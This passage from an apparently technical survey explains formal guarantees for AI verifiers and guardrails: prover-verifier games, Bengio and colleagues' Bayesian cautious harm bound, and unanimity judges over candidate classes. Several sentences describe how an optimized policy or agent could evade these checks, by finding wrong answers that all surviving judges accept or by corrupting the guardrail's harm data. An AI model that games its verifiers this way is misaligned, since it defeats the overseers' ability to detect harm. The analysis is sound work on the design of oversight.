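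Under the first theorem, if the best possible Arthur has a failure rate of ε against the best possible Morgana, then Merlin's patches completely determine the class on some set containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of the data. The restriction to this set is necessary. In one example with 14 images, the first class has six images with one fish each and one with six fruits, and the second class has six images with one fruit each and one with six fish. Arthur can treat a fish as evidence for the first class and a fruit as evidence for the second, and he fails on only two images. But each individual fish appears once in each class, so on its own it is not evidence for either.

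*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) points out that nobody can compute the best Morgana for large inputs. A second theorem therefore uses error rates measured on a test set, the relative strength of the two provers, and a measure of the fish-and-fruit effect. It doesn't assume that a perfect Arthur exists. Wäldchen and colleagues note that for many tasks no strategy is perfect when the patch must be small.

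The developer has to assume that her Morgana is strong enough, instead of assuming realizability. The measured soundness is a held-out error rate against one attacker, and a policy trained for longer could be a stronger attacker. Both provers must choose patches from naturally occurring inputs, so the theorems don't cover a policy that writes the whole input. The experiments used small image datasets such as handwritten digits.

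### A cautious bound on harm

When a judge requires unanimity, a single surviving candidate can block an output, even if that candidate is implausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, instead weight candidates by plausibility. Their candidates are theories of how the world works, and each theory gives a probability that a proposed action causes harm. Bayes' rule gives each theory a posterior weight proportional to its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the data. A guardrail then blocks actions whose probability of harm might be too high.

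The guardrail's bound is the prediction of the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. It doesn't use the average prediction because the true theory may be in the minority.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.009 |
| B | 9% | 20% | 0.018 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

The average prediction is 3.6%, but the cautious bound is theory B's 20%. If the observations are independent draws and the true theory has a positive prior weight, then after some finite number of observations the true probability of harm never exceeds the cautious bound. The theorem doesn't give how many observations that takes, and before then the bound can be too low. If theory C is true and the table describes an early stage, the real risk is 90%.

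Bengio and colleagues also treat observations that depend on one another, which is closer to the case of an agent whose actions shape its data. They use a standard martingale argument to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. The guardrail can therefore bound the true risk at every moment by taking the highest risk predicted by any theory at or above that level. If the true theory has a prior weight of one in a thousand and δ is 5%, a high risk prediction from any theory with a posterior weight of at least 0.005% is enough to block an action. With a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the level is about 4 × 10⁻³², so the rule is nearly as strict as requiring every theory to predict low risk.

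The agent could also corrupt the guardrail's data. Bengio and colleagues describe states of the world in which a harmful outcome is recorded as harmless, and an agent might be able to reach them. In the tutoring service, the equivalent is a solution that fools the teachers into giving it the wrong mark. Under the unanimity rule, one wrong mark is enough to eliminate the perfect judge.

### When no candidate is perfect

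For some tasks, a developer can write down a class that certainly contains the true judgment. Examples include a tolerance for numerical errors, the permitted moves in a puzzle and the valid axioms in a proof system. The task may still be hard. Balcan and colleagues give the example of logical formulas with exactly one satisfying assignment of true and false values. Checking a proposed assignment is easy, but under a standard assumption no efficient algorithm can find the satisfying one for every such formula.

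No comparable class is known for solutions or arguments in ordinary language. The developer could enlarge H, which makes it more likely to contain a perfect judge but leaves more outputs undecided. At the extreme, Seldin's class of every possible assignment of labels must contain a perfect judge, but its unanimous judge accepts only the exact texts that teachers have already marked as right.

If H consists of just 20 existing language-model judges, the formula for many correct solutions requires only about 17,000 traces for η = 10%, ε = 1% and δ = 5%. But the guarantee assumes that one of the 20 never errs. Iyengar found that such judges often accept the same wrong answers, and an optimized policy needs to find only one wrong answer that all the surviving judges accept.

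It isn't enough for the best candidate to be nearly perfect on D. If it wrongly accepts one string in 10¹², and every other survivor accepts that string too, the unanimous judge also accepts it. In PQ learning, Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best candidate has an error rate of η on both the old and the new distribution, no method can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below the order of √η, which is about 10% for η = 1%, ignoring constants. In the Bayesian approach with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. This divergence is an average over the observed distribution, so the closest theory may be badly wrong about rare, harmful actions.

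Trustable verifiers with complete lists of solutions tolerate an imperfect class much better. The developer can measure how often each candidate fails and choose the one that fails on the fewest problems. If the best candidate in H fails on 2% of problems, about 1.5 million sampled problems are enough to find one that fails on at most 3%, compared with 7,200 when a perfect candidate exists. The 3% limit still holds when a policy optimizes its traces against the verifier, as long as the policy doesn't choose the problems.

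The unanimity rule can also work without a perfect candidate. It accepts no wrong output as long as at least one surviving candidate rejects each one. Every candidate may be too strict in its own way. One might reject every solution in Roman numerals, and another every solution that skips a step. Each survives if none of the teachers' right solutions has the feature it rejects. A developer can therefore add strict candidates for every kind of error she can think of, though this leads to more false rejects. She can't confirm by sampling from D that the candidates cover every wrong output, because the wrong outputs they miss may be too rare to appear in the sample.
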